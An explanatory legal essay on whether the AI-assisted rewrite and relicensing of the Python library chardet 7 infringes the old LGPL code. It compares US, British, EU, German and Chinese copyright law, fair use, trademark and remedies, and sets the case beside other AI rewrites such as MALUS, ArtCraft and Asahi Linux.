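
### Britain and China

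The United Kingdom grants copyright to computer-generated works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years. In December 2024 the British government leaned towards repealing the rule, but Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) still listed the UK and Ireland as outliers on authorship in August 2026.

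Blanchard seems the obvious person to have made the arrangements for chardet 7, but Anthropic could argue that it made them by building Claude. In 2006 an English court decided that the man who devised and programmed a pool video game, rather than the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. Anthropic's terms would be useful here, because Anthropic might have a right to assign. A harder problem is that British law also requires a program to be original, which courts now take to mean the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how something with no human author could meet that test, and no court has properly resolved the conflict.

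Chinese courts have been more willing than the US Copyright Office to treat prompting as authorship. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a copyright in a portrait a man made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his prompts, settings and later adjustments reflected his own choices. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim to AI-generated pictures of a children's chair, partly because the claimant couldn't produce records of the creative process. These rulings concern images and don't bind other Chinese courts, but Blanchard's transcripts would help him in China, because they record five days of his decisions.

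Copyright law varies by country, so chardet 7 could be in the public domain in the United States but belong to Blanchard in Britain or China. Under the MIT license, a company that shipped the library worldwide would have had to keep his notice wherever he might own the code. 0BSD doesn't require a notice, so the company can treat his contributions the same way everywhere.

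## Fair use, the shared name and who could sue

If a court found that some protected expression from old chardet had survived in chardet 7, most likely in the compatibility code, Blanchard would fall back on fair use, which he would have to prove. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market. Blanchard cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which excused copied code in a finished product, and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), which excused copying during development.

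### Google v. Oracle and the compatibility code

When Google built Android, it wanted programmers who already knew Java to write apps for the new system. Java comes with a large library of ready-made functions. Each has a declaration, which states its name, its inputs and its place in the library, and implementing code, which performs the task. To get the larger of two numbers, a programmer types a call containing the name "max", and the declaration links that call to the right implementing code. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declarations so that programmers could keep using the calls they knew. Oracle, which owned Java, sued Google.

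The Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the declarations and held, by six votes to two, that Google's use was fair. The table compares the Court's reasons with the facts of chardet 7.

| Factor | *Google v. Oracle* | Protected code surviving in chardet 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Google built a new platform for smartphones | The library does the same job in the same programs |
| Nature of the original | Declarations are closely tied to functions and ideas | The same is true of the interface, but less so of internal logic |
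| Amount | 0.4% of the Java library at issue | Apparently very little |
| Market | Android didn't replace Oracle's product | Version 7 replaces version 6 for everyone who updates |

The precedent fits chardet's interface fairly well. If copyright covered function names like "feed", or the spelling "SHIFT_JIS", Blanchard could argue that he copied them for the same reason Google did, because other people's programs already use them. He couldn't argue that about a method copied from inside universaldetector.py, since no outside program depends on how the old library reached its answer.

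The market factor is the hardest for him. His first list of requirements included keeping the library's name, "as the plan is to replace chardet", and the release notes that Willison quotes call it a "drop-in replacement for chardet 5.x/6.x". In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a use with much the same purpose as the original needs a stronger justification. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross in September 2026 was also based partly on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect that reasoning to come up almost immediately in pending AI cases.

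Blanchard could answer that the harm has to come from the copied expression. People moved to version 7 because their tools installed it and it was faster, and they would have switched even without a table of encoding names. Old chardet was also free, so nobody lost a sale. Pilgrim could reply that copyleft authors get improvements in return for their work, and that companies can now keep those improvements to themselves. That is a real loss, but it comes mostly from the new detection engine, which doesn't appear to copy his.

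The Build, a blog about the database PostgreSQL, argues that *Google v. Oracle* narrowed the question of compatible rewrites without settling it. That seems right. Fair use would probably cover the interface, but Blanchard shouldn't count on it for any internal logic that survived the rewrite.

### Copying during development

Connectix sold a program that let people play Sony PlayStation games on a Mac. To write the program, its engineers repeatedly copied the console's BIOS and disassembled parts of it into readable instructions. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use, mainly because the engineers needed to copy the BIOS to study its functions, which copyright doesn't protect. The court accepted that Sony might lose console sales to a legitimate competitor.

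Blanchard writes that Connectix won because its final product contained no infringing material, but he leaves out that Connectix needed to copy the original code to reach the unprotected ideas in it. The trial judge in *Ross* refused to extend *Connectix* to Westlaw's headnotes because Ross could reach the underlying ideas without copying the headnotes. Blanchard would have a similar problem, since chardet's source is ordinary readable text and its interface is documented. He also can't rely on *Connectix* to excuse any protected code that stayed in the finished library.

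But Blanchard doesn't need *Connectix* to justify the copying done during the rewrite, because the LGPL already permitted it. Section 1 lets anyone make and distribute exact copies of the library with its notices intact, and studying the source is outside the license's scope. So when Claude fetched universaldetector.py from GitHub, the license probably allowed that copy. If Blanchard infringed, he did so on 2 March 2026, by publishing material from the old library under MIT terms.

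This also answers what Kladaric calls the sharpest point in the GitHub debate, a question about whether someone could run leaked Windows source code through a language model and release the result as open source. Kladaric thinks the only difference from chardet is whether one sympathizes with the copyright holder. But a person with leaked Windows code has no license to copy it at all, so giving it to the model could already be infringement, and Microsoft could also claim that the code is a trade secret. If the new program contained no protected expression from Windows, however, Microsoft's copyright would not cover it, just as the copyright in earlier versions of chardet would not cover chardet 7 if it were independent.

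### Keeping the name

Copyright doesn't protect a name as short as "chardet", and the LGPL has no rule about what anyone may call a modified version. Its preamble says recipients should know when they don't have the original, but the license requires notices in the changed files for that purpose, not a new name.

Trademark law governs names, and the test is whether people are likely to be confused about where a product comes from. Pilgrim would probably lose a trademark case. In the United States, use can create a trademark without registration, but three years without use is evidence that the owner has abandoned it. Pilgrim used the name first but stopped in 2011, and Blanchard has published the releases for more than a decade. Meeker suggests that Blanchard may therefore effectively control the name. The name is also a weak trademark because it merely shortens "character detection".

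Other people's objections are mostly about trust. Python's installer downloads libraries from a public collection called the Python Package Index (PyPI). A project that requires chardet without naming a version gets the newest one, so many users received the rewrite and its new license without choosing either. Kladaric argues that Blanchard can't call 7.0.0 an independent work while shipping it as the next version of the old one. In his view, the value lies in twelve years of trust in the name, and Blanchard should have released the rewrite as "chardetect" under the MIT license and kept maintaining chardet 6 with security fixes. He concedes that PyPI is built around continuity and offers no way to split a name between two projects.

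Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old one because switching names would have meant deprecating chardet, showing warnings to everyone who installed it, and waiting for projects to move, which some never would. He adds that because chardet is downloaded so often, a faster version could save a measurable amount of energy. These are good reasons for an upgrade but weaker ones for changing the license in the same release, because an LGPL version 7 would have been just as fast.

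The Build contrasts chardet with pgBackRest, a backup tool for PostgreSQL. When its author announced in April 2026 that he was archiving the project, the consultancy PGX published a continuation under the same license but, at his request, with a different name, pgxbackup. The comparison is a little unfair to Blanchard, because he had run chardet for years and PGX was new to pgBackRest. But it shows that users can tell what they are installing when a fork has its own name.

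The shared name is poor evidence of derivation. It shows that Blanchard meant to replace the old library, which he has never denied, but it doesn't show whose expression is in the code. Netscape kept its browser's name when it replaced most of the code between versions 4 and 6. Netscape didn't need anyone's permission, but the example shows that versions with the same name don't necessarily share much source code. Kladaric also goes too far in saying that Pilgrim would have had no grounds to object to a renamed project. If the code contains Pilgrim's expression, it infringes under any name. Legally, the name matters most to the market factor in fair use, because sharing it is how version 7 displaced version 6 so quickly.

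### Who could sue

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a lawsuit, takedown notice or settlement over chardet. Kladaric notes that Pilgrim made no legal threat in his post and did not reply in the more than two hundred comments that followed, some of which offered to fund a lawsuit. Corbet predicted in March that the license change would probably stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not succeed.

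Others besides Pilgrim could sue. The Build describes old chardet as a collection of separate copyrights, with no agreement that transfers them to the project. A surviving passage might belong to whoever now holds Netscape's rights or to whoever wrote a later patch, and a settlement with Pilgrim wouldn't bind that owner.

The risk won't disappear soon, because US copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Pilgrim's copyright will last until at least 2096. Meeker worries that such rights will pass to heirs who don't care about open source, or who dislike it.

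An American author must normally register a work before suing over it, and the Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a pending application isn't enough. Pilgrim could still register his 2006 port, but an owner who registers after the infringement began can't recover attorney's fees or statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Courts tend to treat a series of similar infringements as a single infringement that began with the first, so registering now probably wouldn't make those remedies available for later releases.

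Unless Pilgrim had registered the copyright before March 2026, he could claim only his actual losses and Blanchard's profits, and he would have to pay his own lawyers. The losses and profits are both probably close to zero, because the library is free and Blanchard maintains it in his spare time.

He has three years to sue after a claim arises. He knew about 7.0.0 by 4 March 2026, so he would have to sue over that release by early March 2029. Any later release that copies protected material starts its own three-year period, and chardet's changelog lists version 7.6.0 on 14 August 2026. But he may find less to object to in the newer versions. Null-byte counting, for example, was one of the two substantive overlaps Blanchard had reported. Since 7.5.1, the library has chosen the byte order of unmarked UTF-16 text mainly by decoding it both ways and comparing the results, and it uses null bytes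 only to break near-ties.

Pilgrim's most useful remedy would be an injunction, a court order to stop distributing the infringing versions, but judges don't grant one automatically. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that violating the conditions of an open-source license can be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The trial court then still denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction because he hadn't shown actual harm. Even if Pilgrim won an injunction, it might not restore the old license as he had asked, since Blanchard could replace the infringing code instead.

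A takedown notice would be cheaper, and under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Pilgrim could ask GitHub and PyPI to remove chardet 7 without registering his copyright. Blanchard could send a counter-notice, and the hosts would normally restore the files within 14 business days unless Pilgrim sued. Removing such a popular library for even two weeks would disrupt many projects, giving Pilgrim considerable leverage. But he would need to identify the work Blanchard had copied and believe in good faith that the copying was unlawful. A knowingly false notice could make him liable for damages.

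### The license as a contract

Only copyright owners can sue for copyright infringement. In *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a charity that bought a Vizio television is instead trying to enforce a copyleft license as a contract. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts, says the charity bought the television in 2018 and found software on it under version 2 of the GPL. The charity asked for the source code, considered the answers inadequate and sued in a California court in 2021. Its complaint makes similar claims under LGPL 2.1, chardet's license.

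The charity argues that it is a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone a contract between others is meant to benefit. It says Vizio accepted the GPL by using the software, and that the license gives buyers a right to the source code. Vizio answered that federal copyright law overrides such contract claims. A federal court rejected that argument, and in December 2023 the state court denied Vizio's request to decide the case without a trial.

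The later rulings have been mixed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports a tentative ruling in which the judge leaned towards finding that Vizio owed the charity the source code. Later in December 2025, she held that the GPL doesn't require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software on the television. The charity says it never claimed that modified televisions must keep working. Baker Botts reports that in February 2026 she left the main questions to a jury, including whether buyers can enforce the license and whether a menu on the television that offered the source code created a separate contract.

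PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave 10 August 2026 as the trial date, but in early December the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". In its annual review, *Become a Sustainer Now!*, the Conservancy says it expects the case to establish the right of third parties to enforce copyleft licenses.

A win for the charity would have little direct effect on Blanchard, because the charity wants Vizio's source code and chardet 7's source is already public. The contract theory also wouldn't extend the LGPL to more programs, because the license would still cover only works based on the library. If someone sued Blanchard for breach of contract only to stop him from copying and publishing, the claim would be so similar to a copyright claim that federal law might override it.

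The theory could matter more to a company that sold a product containing a modified, closed-source chardet 7. If the library is a derivative work, the company's customers might be able to demand the modified library's source code even if they own no copyright in it.

### The position of users

In an issue opened shortly after the release, an NVIDIA employee who was not speaking for the company called version 7.0.0 "absolutely toxic" and doubted that NVIDIA's lawyers would approve it. Kladaric concludes that no company with a functioning legal team will use the library, and that the rewrite made chardet less usable than it was under the LGPL. One employee's opinion can't support such a broad claim, but companies that once had familiar obligations do now face an unresolved dispute.

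Someone can infringe copyright without knowing it, so a company that ships chardet 7 in its product can't rely entirely on Blanchard's license. It also can't expect him to cover its losses, because 0BSD disclaims all warranties. A lawsuit against a user seems unlikely, since nobody appears to have sued even Blanchard, and the passages in question are small enough to replace quickly. A company that only runs the library on its own computers faces even less risk, because the LGPL doesn't restrict running it.

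Staying on chardet 6.0.0 avoids the dispute, but that version appears to get no fixes. The changelog lists only 7.x releases between late March and August 2026.

Companies that ship the library can also treat chardet 7 as if it were still under the LGPL, which many already know how to do from earlier versions. If chardet 7 is a work based on the old library, the automatic license in section 10 should give these companies permission from Pilgrim and the other contributors. If it isn't, complying was unnecessary but took little work. A lawyer might object that Blanchard never distributed these copies under the LGPL, but Pilgrim could hardly complain about companies following it, since he asked for that license.

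This precaution doesn't help a company that wants to improve chardet 7 and keep its improvements closed. That company could remove the compatibility code, which contains the passages most likely to cause trouble, and call the detection engine directly.

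## How European and British law would treat the rewrite

The LGPL names no governing law, and its definition of a derivative work depends on copyright law, which differs from country to country. Courts normally apply the law of the country where the alleged infringement happened. If Pilgrim sued over downloads in Germany, German law would decide whether chardet 7 needed his permission, so the license could cover the library there but not in the United States. Writing about the chardet case in June, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the legal questions about AI-generated code to take years to resolve on both sides of the Atlantic.

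### The Software Directive

EU countries base their copyright rules for programs on *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive. Article 1 protects a program's expression in any form, but not the ideas and principles behind any part of it, including its interfaces. Copyright also doesn't protect logic and algorithms to the extent that they consist of ideas. A program qualifies for protection if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", which requires some free and creative choices.

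Under Article 4, only the owner may copy the program, in whole or in part, or translate, adapt, arrange or otherwise alter it. Pilgrim's port from C++ to Python would plainly need permission, and so would Corbet's imagined Lisp version. The directive doesn't define when a heavily altered program becomes a new one. Temporary copies also count, so Claude probably made a copy when it loaded universaldetector.py into its context, but the LGPL allows that.

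Article 5(3) lets anyone entitled to use a program observe, study and test how it works in order to find the ideas behind it, and Article 8 voids any contract term that forbids this. Blanchard could therefore run old versions of chardet and compare their output with the new library's, even if the license prohibited it.

Article 6 deals with decompilation, which turns a program's machine code back into something like source code. In *Recreating Adobe*, Guadamuz (2026) explains that the result lacks the original's comments and much of its structure, but that language models can now infer what the functions do and rewrite them in another language. The directive allows decompilation without permission only if it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs. The information needed must not already be readily available, and nobody may use what they learn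 from decompiling to develop a program "substantially similar in its expression". These limits hardly affect chardet, whose source anyone can read, but they matter much more to someone who has a model decompile a closed program to replace it.

### SAS Institute v. World Programming

SAS Institute sells statistics software that customers control by writing scripts in its SAS Language. A British company, World Programming, wrote a rival program that ran the same scripts and produced the same results. Its programmers, who never saw SAS's source code, studied SAS's manuals and bought copies of a cheap teaching edition, then ran scripts through both programs and corrected their own program where the results differed.

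The English High Court referred *SAS Institute v WPL* to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In 2012, the CJEU held that the EU's Software Directive doesn't protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files, because they are not forms of expression of the program. The directive protects source code and object code because someone can reproduce the program from them. The judges thought that protecting functionality would let companies monopolize ideas. They left open whether the SAS Language might be protected as a work of its own under general copyright law.

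The ruling gives less protection to people who have read the source code. The judges said that copyright in a program "cannot be infringed" where a lawful user had no access to the source code and only studied, observed and tested the program, as World Programming did. But if someone obtained the source code for a language or data format and used it to create similar elements, that could be partial reproduction. Blanchard's situation is closer to this, at least for the compatibility code, which Claude wrote after reading the old file.

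Blanchard could still copy what old chardet does, because copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality even from people who have read the source. But he loses the automatic defense, so a court would have to examine what he took. The CJEU also held that part of a work is protected only if it expresses its author's intellectual creation. A list that matches encodings to their Windows counterparts seems to contain little of that, even if Claude took the list from the old source.

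Parameter names and default values are probably safe to copy too. SAS had complained that its rival copied keywords, options and defaults described in its manuals. The judges answered that such words and figures aren't intellectual creations on their own, though their choice, sequence and combination can be. Chardet's old confidence threshold of 0.20 is one such figure.

When the case returned to England, SAS won only on limited copying from its manuals into World Programming's own manual. In the Court of Appeal's *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (2013), Lord Justice Lewison complained that the European judges' language was at times "disappointingly compressed, if not obscure". He explained that the fewer choices an author has, the less likely the result is to be an intellectual creation. The law firm Burges Salmon (2013) concluded that a claimant would struggle without proof of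 both access to the source code and copying from it. Pilgrim can prove access but has little evidence that the detection engine was copied.

### Jun's question about the architecture

Chan-jo Jun, a German software-licensing lawyer, spoke at the FOSS Backstage conference in Berlin in March 2026, two weeks after chardet 7 was released. According to Blanchard, Jun argued that courts should look past textual similarity and ask whether the copyrighted "functionality architecture" is the same. Blanchard says Jun also conceded that relicensing could be legal if the output has a genuinely new architecture, whatever tool produced it.

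Blanchard has an obvious interest in that concession, and the published summary of the talk is much harsher about AI-written code. Jun and Kotulla (2026) write in *AI-Generated Code* that tools such as GitHub Copilot "are not creative geniuses – they copy!" They warn that anyone who still distributes AI-generated code has "conditional intent" to break the law, which in German law means recognizing that an act may be unlawful and accepting the risk. The summary doesn't mention chardet. It is compatible with what Blanchard reports, because conditional intent would make an infringement more serious, while the comparison of architectures helps to decide whether there is one.

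The phrase "functionality architecture" is awkward after *SAS* because the directive does not protect functionality, though it can give architecture some protection. EU law counts preparatory design material as part of a program if a program can later result from it. A document that set out every prober in old chardet, with its states and the way it passes results to the others, might meet that condition, but advice to run the checks that take the least computation first would not.

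If Jun's question is the right one, chardet 7 does well, because it has no probers and scores text by a different method. Its opening checks run in a similar order to the original's, but that similarity is closer to a principle than to a detailed design. A new architecture can't settle the whole case, though, because Article 4 covers copying "in part", and a programmer can copy one function from the original into an otherwise new program. The compatibility code would still need a line-by-line comparison.

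The protection of design material could also create legal risk for rewrites that look cleaner than Blanchard's, in which one model writes a specification and a second writes code from it. If the specification repeats the old design in enough detail, it may itself be a copy or an adaptation. The second model would then be working from protected material, even though it was never given the source code.

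### Works modified by AI

The Frankfurt Regional Court dealt with an AI-altered text in December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Copyrightability of AI-Generated song lyrics* reports that a songwriter said she had written lyrics without AI, and a producer used the music generator Suno to turn them into a song. She made small changes to the words during this process, and Suno probably made some too. According to The Decoder's *German court says "It's AI" isn't enough to void copyright*, another artist asked for the rights, was refused, and used significant parts of the lyrics anyway. The songwriter sued the company that distributed the other artist's versions.

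The court held that the lyrics kept their copyright even though AI had produced the music. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* summarizes the ruling as meaning that the original's copyright covers an AI-modified work as long as the original text and its protectable components remain sufficiently identifiable. Hogan Lovells says the songwriter could stop distribution of the whole song, although she owned only the lyrics.

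A court could easily apply that rule to code. Passing a program through Claude wouldn't remove Pilgrim's rights if a reader could still recognize his protected expression in the result. One surviving function might also be enough to stop distribution of all of chardet 7, at least until Blanchard replaced it, which is much easier than taking the words out of a song. But the Frankfurt lyrics had only minor changes, while chardet 7 keeps hardly any of the old text. Pilgrim would therefore have to point to a recognizable structure and show that the program's functionality hadn't dictated it.

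In April 2026, the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court decided a case closer to chardet's situation. Someone had used AI to make a new version of a photograph of a dog underwater without the photographer's consent. Taylor Wessing reports that the court dismissed the claim because the new image didn't reproduce the photographer's protected creative choices, even though it started from the photograph. By the same reasoning, Blanchard could start from his knowledge of old chardet and still produce a program that doesn't infringe.

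### Lyrics stored in a model

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced from its training data. The court held that the model itself contained copies. According to datenrecht.ch, it was enough that the model contained the texts in a reproducible form. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence, and thought it irrelevant that the model stores them only as probabilities.

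LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) also held the OpenAI companies liable for damages. It treated OpenAI as responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers even though users had typed the prompts. Taylor Wessing lists an appeal as pending.

If Claude can recite a file from old chardet, a court that followed this ruling would find a copy of the file in Claude's weights. Nobody has published evidence that it can. Blanchard's test showed that Claude could explain the old design, with mistakes, but not that it could reproduce the code. The argument from length and complexity would also apply to only some parts of a program. Two programmers could easily write the same check for byte-order marks, but a matching table of several thousand character frequencies would almost certainly come from copying.

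A programmer's choices are also more often forced than a songwriter's, so a court would first have to decide whether a memorized passage of code was creative enough to protect. OpenAI had no license for the lyrics, whereas the LGPL lets anyone copy chardet on certain conditions. In any case, a finding that Claude's weights infringe copyright would be against Anthropic, not Blanchard.

The same chamber in Munich largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno on 31 July 2026. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the judges again found memorization in Germany and also found adaptation of the songs. They applied American law to the copies Suno made during training and decided that the training wasn't fair use. A German court hearing the chardet case might likewise apply the law of the place where Blanchard worked to any copying during the rewrite, and German law to the downloads.

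Courts elsewhere may not follow Munich. A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model wasn't an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had accepted that the model stored no copies of them, so the two courts had different facts before them. The Getty decision is also under appeal. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court has asked the CJEU whether a chatbot reproduces a press article when its answer contains all or part of the text. The CJEU's ruling would apply throughout the EU.

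### The British rule on adaptations

British law started from the same directive and has remained close to EU law since the United Kingdom left the EU, but section 21 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is more explicit about programs. It defines an adaptation of a program as an arrangement, an altered version or a translation, with translation including conversion into a different computer language. This would expressly cover the Lisp version of chardet. The definition doesn't help much with the version 7 rewrite, which is in the same language as the original, so Pilgrim would have to argue that chardet 7 is an altered version.

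He would also have to show that Blanchard had taken the whole or a "substantial part" of the old program. In *Ibcos v. Barclays* (1994), a programmer wrote a business package for agricultural dealers, then left the company and wrote a competing one. The two programs shared spelling mistakes and redundant code that he couldn't explain. The judge found infringement in the structure as well as the text, and thought the American method from *Altai* unhelpful.

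*Ibcos* is the nearest British parallel to a maintainer who rewrites a program he knows well. The two programs in that case shared mistakes that resemble chardet's odd replacement of ISO-8859-5 with Windows-1251, but the mistakes were only evidence of copying, and the defendant had copied far more than those. British judges at the time asked whether a defendant had taken too much of the author's skill and labor. Since *SAS*, they ask whether the copied part expresses the author's intellectual creation, which is harder to show for functional code.

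### Where the result could differ from the American one

A European court would probably agree with an American one about the detection engine, because it would have just as much trouble finding Pilgrim's expression there. The compatibility code is riskier in Europe. In *Altai*, the American judges excused a few copied lists and macros that contributed little to the program as a whole. But in *Infopaq* (2009), the CJEU held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article can infringe if it expresses the author's own creation. Copying a single original method from universaldetector.py might therefore infringe, however small its share of the library.

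Blanchard also would not be able to fall back on fair use, because EU and British law have no general fair use rule. They have only specific exceptions, such as those in Articles 5 and 6, and none of these lets a developer keep copied internal logic in a finished program. He would have less need for such a defense for the interface, since *SAS* and Article 1 leave most of it unprotected.

Pilgrim would find it easier to bring a case in Germany. He wouldn't have to register his copyright first, and German courts normally grant an injunction against an infringer without requiring proof of financial harm. But they do require proof of who wrote what. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg for violating the GPL. He lost in 2016 and again on appeal in 2019 because he hadn't shown precisely enough which protected parts of the code were his and had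 ended up in VMware's product. Pilgrim would have to provide the same proof for chardet, which he translated from Netscape's program.

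## Other AI rewrites and what they mean for copyleft

Pilgrim would have trouble proving his case in any country because so little of old chardet seems to have survived. Other copyright owners may find it easier or harder, depending on what the model was given and how much of the original it kept. The table compares chardet 7 with four other rewrites. MALUS is a satirical service that offers to free companies from open-source licenses, and ArtCraft is a set of free programs modeled on Adobe's. The developers of Asahi Linux, which runs on Apple's newer Macs, say that people have used AI to disguise copies of their code. The last row is a direct port, in which a model translates a program line by line.

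| Rewrite | What the model had | What the new program keeps | Owner's best claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chardet 7 | Five old source files | The interface and some small tables | Copyright in the compatibility code | Weak |
| MALUS | Another model's specification | Behavior and interface | Copyright in structure that the specification passed on | Weak, unless the specification is very detailed |
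| ArtCraft | Published formats and observed behavior, according to its developer | Features and familiar screens | Breach of contract or patent infringement | Unclear |
| Copies of Asahi Linux | The source code | Apparently much of the code | Copyright infringement | Strong if the copying is as described |
| Direct port | The source code | Everything except the language | Copyright infringement | Very strong |

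### Ports and disguised copies

A direct port is the clearest example of a derivative work. Like the Lisp version of chardet that Corbet imagined, it changes only the programming language, so the copyright owner could prove it is derivative by comparing the two versions.

Not every AI port is a translation, though. Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, describes having an AI port one of his own libraries to another language. It worked from the library's tests and arrived at a different design that did much the same things. If the library had belonged to someone else, the owner would have had a much weaker claim, because tests mostly record what a program should do. (The tests are themselves code, so anyone who copied them into the new project would still need a license for them.)

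The Asahi Linux case is closer to a direct port. According to Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy*, the project usually chose a permissive license such as MIT and wanted other projects to be able to reuse its drivers. In November 2026, its developers announced that they were moving all their code to the GPL, version 2 or later. In a statement quoted at length in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), they accused unnamed people of taking unfinished features "straight out of our personal forks". They said these people had published the code without credit or "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide its origin.

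The developers add that the MIT license "explicitly allows this", which is wrong. Prakash (2026) points out in *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* that keeping the copyright notice is the license's one real condition, so anyone who strips it out is already in breach. A light rewrite wouldn't change that if the code were still recognizable. If someone deleted the notice from a copied file, the developers might also have a DMCA claim. The Ninth Circuit distinguished this kind of claim from one over merely writing similar code without a notice. If the developers' account is accurate, they have a much better case than Pilgrim. But they haven't named anyone, so outsiders can't compare the code.

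Much of a driver's value also lies in facts about the hardware. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one developer worked on Thunderbolt support, alongside other projects, for nearly five years. Among other things, the team had to work out that some seemingly random writes to the power-management hardware reset the Thunderbolt controller. Copyright doesn't protect that discovery or the years of work on Thunderbolt support. Someone who learned the fact from Asahi's code and used it to write a new driver would have no obligation to the project, whether the license was MIT or the GPL.

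The GPL does help against people who copy the code itself, because a company that sold a modified version would have to offer customers the source. Prakash notes that this would also make copying easier to spot. The developers can switch to the GPL without asking every past contributor, because MIT allows others to include the code in a GPL project if they keep the notices. But the versions Asahi Linux has already released under MIT remain available under that license, and the switch creates difficulties for OpenBSD, an operating system whose support for these Macs depends on Asahi's bootloader.

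### MALUS

Mike Nolan and Dylan Ayrey presented MALUS at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference in Brussels. They had ChatGPT write a specification of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript package, then pasted the specification into a new session, which wrote a replacement. MALUS offers to do this for every open-source package a company uses, and promises "Legally distinct code with corporate-friendly licensing".

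MALUS appears to be a working business as well as satire. Willison calls the site "brutal satire" in *MALUS* (2026), and Meeker calls it a hoax in *Malus*. Cory Doctorow reports in Pluralistic's *The (other) problem with automatic conversion of free software to proprietary software* (2026) that Nolan told the news site 404 Media that MALUS does take money and deliver code. Nolan wanted to alert the free software movement to the danger.

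If MALUS works as described, an owner could hardly object to the first model reading the source, since open-source licenses allow copying and study. The owner would have to show that the specification carried over protected expression, or that the second model reproduced the original from its training data. The first argument is more promising. The specification for left-pad was longer than the program itself. That matters little for such a simple package, but an equally detailed specification of a large program could carry over that program's structure function by function, and the published descriptions of MALUS mention no monitor to remove such details.

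Doctorow thinks MALUS's customers would be disappointed for another reason. Since AI-written code has no copyright, he argues, a company that distributed it couldn't stop anyone from copying or reselling it. This is probably right in the United States for code a model produces with so little human direction. But the company could still keep the source secret and ship only machine code, which copyleft is meant to prevent. It might also bind its own customers by contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the license on a CD-ROM of telephone listings even though it assumed copyright didn't cover the listings.

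### ArtCraft

In October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas released free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He made them with Claude Opus 5.5, which, according to Guadamuz, had come out just over two weeks earlier. Thomas describes the programs as clean-room reimplementations based on public specifications and watching how Adobe's software behaves. His image editor, for example, relies on Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny.

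If the claim is true, Adobe has little chance of winning a case over its code. World Programming worked in much the same way, and the CJEU held that it could copy what SAS's software did. Adobe might object to copied icons or screen layouts, which can have their own copyright, but functional menus are harder to protect. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an American appeals court treated a spreadsheet's menu commands as a method of operation that anyone may copy.

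A contract claim could be more dangerous. SAS also sued World Programming in the United States, where the courts found that the company had broken the license on SAS's teaching edition. SAS won about $79 million on that claim and related claims for fraud and unfair practices. Adobe could bring a similar claim against Thomas if he studied its programs after accepting terms that forbid reverse engineering. It could also look for features covered by its patents, because creating something independently is no defense to patent infringement.

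### The economics of copyleft

Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft worked because writing a replacement cost more than complying with the license. Bruce Perens told The Register in March that the economics of software development had collapsed. According to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening*, he also confirmed that people can now use AI to put any open-source code under any license.

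The legal part of this is too broad, since a direct port or a disguised copy remains under the original license. The economic part is convincing for a library like chardet, whose rewrite took five days. Hatta is more careful. He expects avoiding copyleft to cost less than complying with it, one library at a time, except for the largest systems. He lists readline, which handles typing on the command line, among the programs that would once have taken years to replace. Ronacher has already started a replacement for it, partly because he dislikes readline's GPL license.

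However, Hatta makes evasion sound easier than it is. He suggests that someone could give an assistant the GPL source, ask for a rewrite, and call the result "clean-room by construction", but a rewrite isn't clean-room if the model has the source in its context. He is more convincing when he says that most maintainers couldn't afford to sue a large company over the result. Ronacher also expects few lawsuits, because he thinks everyone involved will be afraid of setting a precedent.

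Meeker doubts that such rewrites make business sense. A company that reimplements a project to escape its license has to maintain its own version without the original community to find bugs and security holes. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that private forks take an average of 5,160 hours of work per release cycle, at a cost of $258,000. In her article on chardet, Meeker says the bigger question is whether anyone will trust a fork enough to use it.

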